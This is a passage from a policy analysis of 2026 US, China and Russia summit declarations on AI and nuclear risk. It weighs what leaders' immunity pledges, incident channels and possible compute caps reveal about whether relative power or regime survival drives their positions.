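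Putin's remark is legally accurate, since a declaration like this is not binding. It is also an unusually frank description of what research on compliance would predict for agreements with personalist rulers.

### Immunity as protection for rulers

The third point is the only one in AI and arms diplomacy in these years that concerns rulers as individuals. It came more than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reads the declaration as the work of three men who agree on little except that none of them should answer to anyone. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters that the pushback against courts was the most interesting part of the declaration.

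It helps Putin somewhat, though less than it may seem. The three governments do not belong to the court and cannot cancel its warrants. Under the court's founding treaty, official immunity does not prevent prosecution, and member states still have a duty to arrest him. It was already doubtful that they would. In September 2024 Putin visited Mongolia, a member, which did not arrest him. The court's judges later found Mongolia in breach of its obligations. But he had stayed away from a summit in South Africa the year before. Because Beijing and Washington have both publicly opposed the court, more members may decide they can safely ignore the warrant.

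A ruler also loses much of his immunity after he leaves office, when he is more likely to need it. A serving head of state has almost complete immunity from foreign courts, but a former one keeps it only for official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether those include war crimes. A new government at home can waive his immunity or put him on trial itself, and a domestic trial is probably a greater danger to a personalist ruler than prosecution in The Hague.

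The pledge also offers no protection against force. Washington had not recognised Maduro as Venezuela's president since 2019, so when American troops seized him, it could say he had no presidential immunity. Any ruler reading the pledge's words about state consent would remember that the United States, one of its three signatories, had ignored them within the year.

In the earlier worked example, a personalist ruler who expected to die in prison after losing office (F = −1) needed a payment of 0.039 to accept an AI limit that slightly reduced his chance of survival. If the immunity pledge improved his prospects a little, to F = −0.9, he would still need 0.037. A safe place of exile backed by a government that had kept such promises before would lower the payment far more.

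The pledge is poor evidence that authoritarian rulers seek a special kind of bargain, because Trump, an elected leader, wanted it too. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that Trump used his opening remarks to attack the court, on which his government has imposed sanctions. The United States has objected to the court for more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties, mainly because it might prosecute American soldiers. China and Russia also have a general interest in keeping foreign judges out of their affairs. Still, the text included an assurance about rulers' personal safety but no arms control talks, and Putin gave up nothing in return. If Trump's government ever wants to trade such an assurance for a limit on weapons, it has already given away the part that was easiest to concede.

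### Costs and checks

Measured by what a ruler would lose and what his rivals could see, the record looks like this. (The Chinese summit endorsement of 2023 belongs in the same class as the nuclear pledge.)

| Item | Evidence that it exists | Cost to an authoritarian ruler | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments' accounts | Almost none | No |
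| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' accounts | Almost none | Only whether it meets |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' accounts, no published rules | Embarrassment if he uses it | Only if it learns of an incident some other way |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | American account only | Almost none on the narrow reading | No |
| Dialogue on nuclear risks, November 2026 | Joint declaration, no date | Almost none | Only whether it meets |
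| Immunity of officials, November 2026 | Joint declaration | None, and some benefit | Partly, by watching whether governments arrest or sanction leaders |

No item includes inspections. None would affect the police, and none would stop a company from training a model.

This makes it hard to learn much about rulers' motives. A ruler who feared for his position would accept everything in the table, and so would a secure one who cared only about his country's power. We can learn more about their motives from what they have refused.

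### How much relative power explains

China's refusal to join nuclear arms control talks is the clearest case for relative power as an explanation. Beijing argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has roughly 600 warheads, against some 3,700 in the American military stockpile and over 4,000 in the Russian one. China was already saying in 1982 that the superpowers should make deep cuts before it joined. It has kept that position under Deng Xiaoping, two successors who shared power with their colleagues, and Xi, even though the way China was ruled changed a great deal over those decades.

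The effect of relative power is harder to identify for AI, because it can explain opposite choices. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, believes that China trails in chips and models and may want talks to slow the leader. Bessent agrees at least about the gap, saying that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips and that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced one it could buy under licence.

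A country that is behind in AI should campaign for a low cap on training compute and reject a freeze on new chips. Suppose that America can train models with 10 units of compute and China with 2 (invented numbers). A cap of 2 would eliminate the American lead, and a cap of 10 would still allow China to catch up. A freeze would keep the ratio at five to one for as long as it lasted.

China has not publicly proposed a low cap on training. It has asked for talks, shared definitions and a larger role for other countries in AI governance. That would be an oddly indirect approach if its main aim were to slow American companies. It could be hoping that American politicians will restrain those companies themselves, or it may expect Washington to reject a cap. Chinese leaders may also think they can catch up, and so not want any cap. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because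 China is trying to build its own supply, which suggests confidence, or at least determination.

American behaviour fits the relative power explanation better than Chinese behaviour does. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, as expected of a leader with an advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites a consultant, George Chen, who thought trade in farm goods was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Washington was thus asking China to cooperate on AI risks while offering nothing on AI in exchange, which makes Chinese caution unsurprising.

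Mistrust also shapes the incident channel. In EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution predicted that it would start modestly, with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Neither government has published a threshold for reporting incidents, so this vagueness isn't unique to autocracies.

### Where regime survival helps

Regime survival does better at explaining which statements authoritarian leaders make readily. Xi said in almost the same words in Washington and in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control. American officials take this to mean that soldiers should be able to stop a machine. For Xi, who has spent four years purging his generals, it can also mean that the order should come from him, and for censors, that chatbots should say only what the party allows. Because the phrase serves all these purposes, he can easily keep repeating it without deciding which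 meaning binds him.

It also helps explain why nobody has proposed limits on surveillance. But the United States hasn't asked for any, so China has had no request to refuse.

If Xi's growing personal power had changed what he would accept, China's position should have shifted between 2018 and 2026, as he removed term limits and then most of his top generals. It has barely moved on autonomous weapons and hasn't moved at all on nuclear talks. The one possible exception is the change between the 2023 summit in The Hague and the 2024 summit in Seoul, but the more detailed text in Seoul explains it at least as well. A defender of the regime survival theory could correctly reply that weak commitments give a ruler no occasion to show his fears, but that means the theory has passed no real test in this field either.

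Exchanging methods for testing models before release might be a modest first test. Xi would give up little, because China already requires such tests, and Bessent has said that Washington expects the exchange. If China agreed to compare tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking but refused to show Americans how its regulators test for political content, that would suggest it was worried about control at home, since the political tests have no military value. If it refused both, secrecy between rivals would be enough to explain the refusal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
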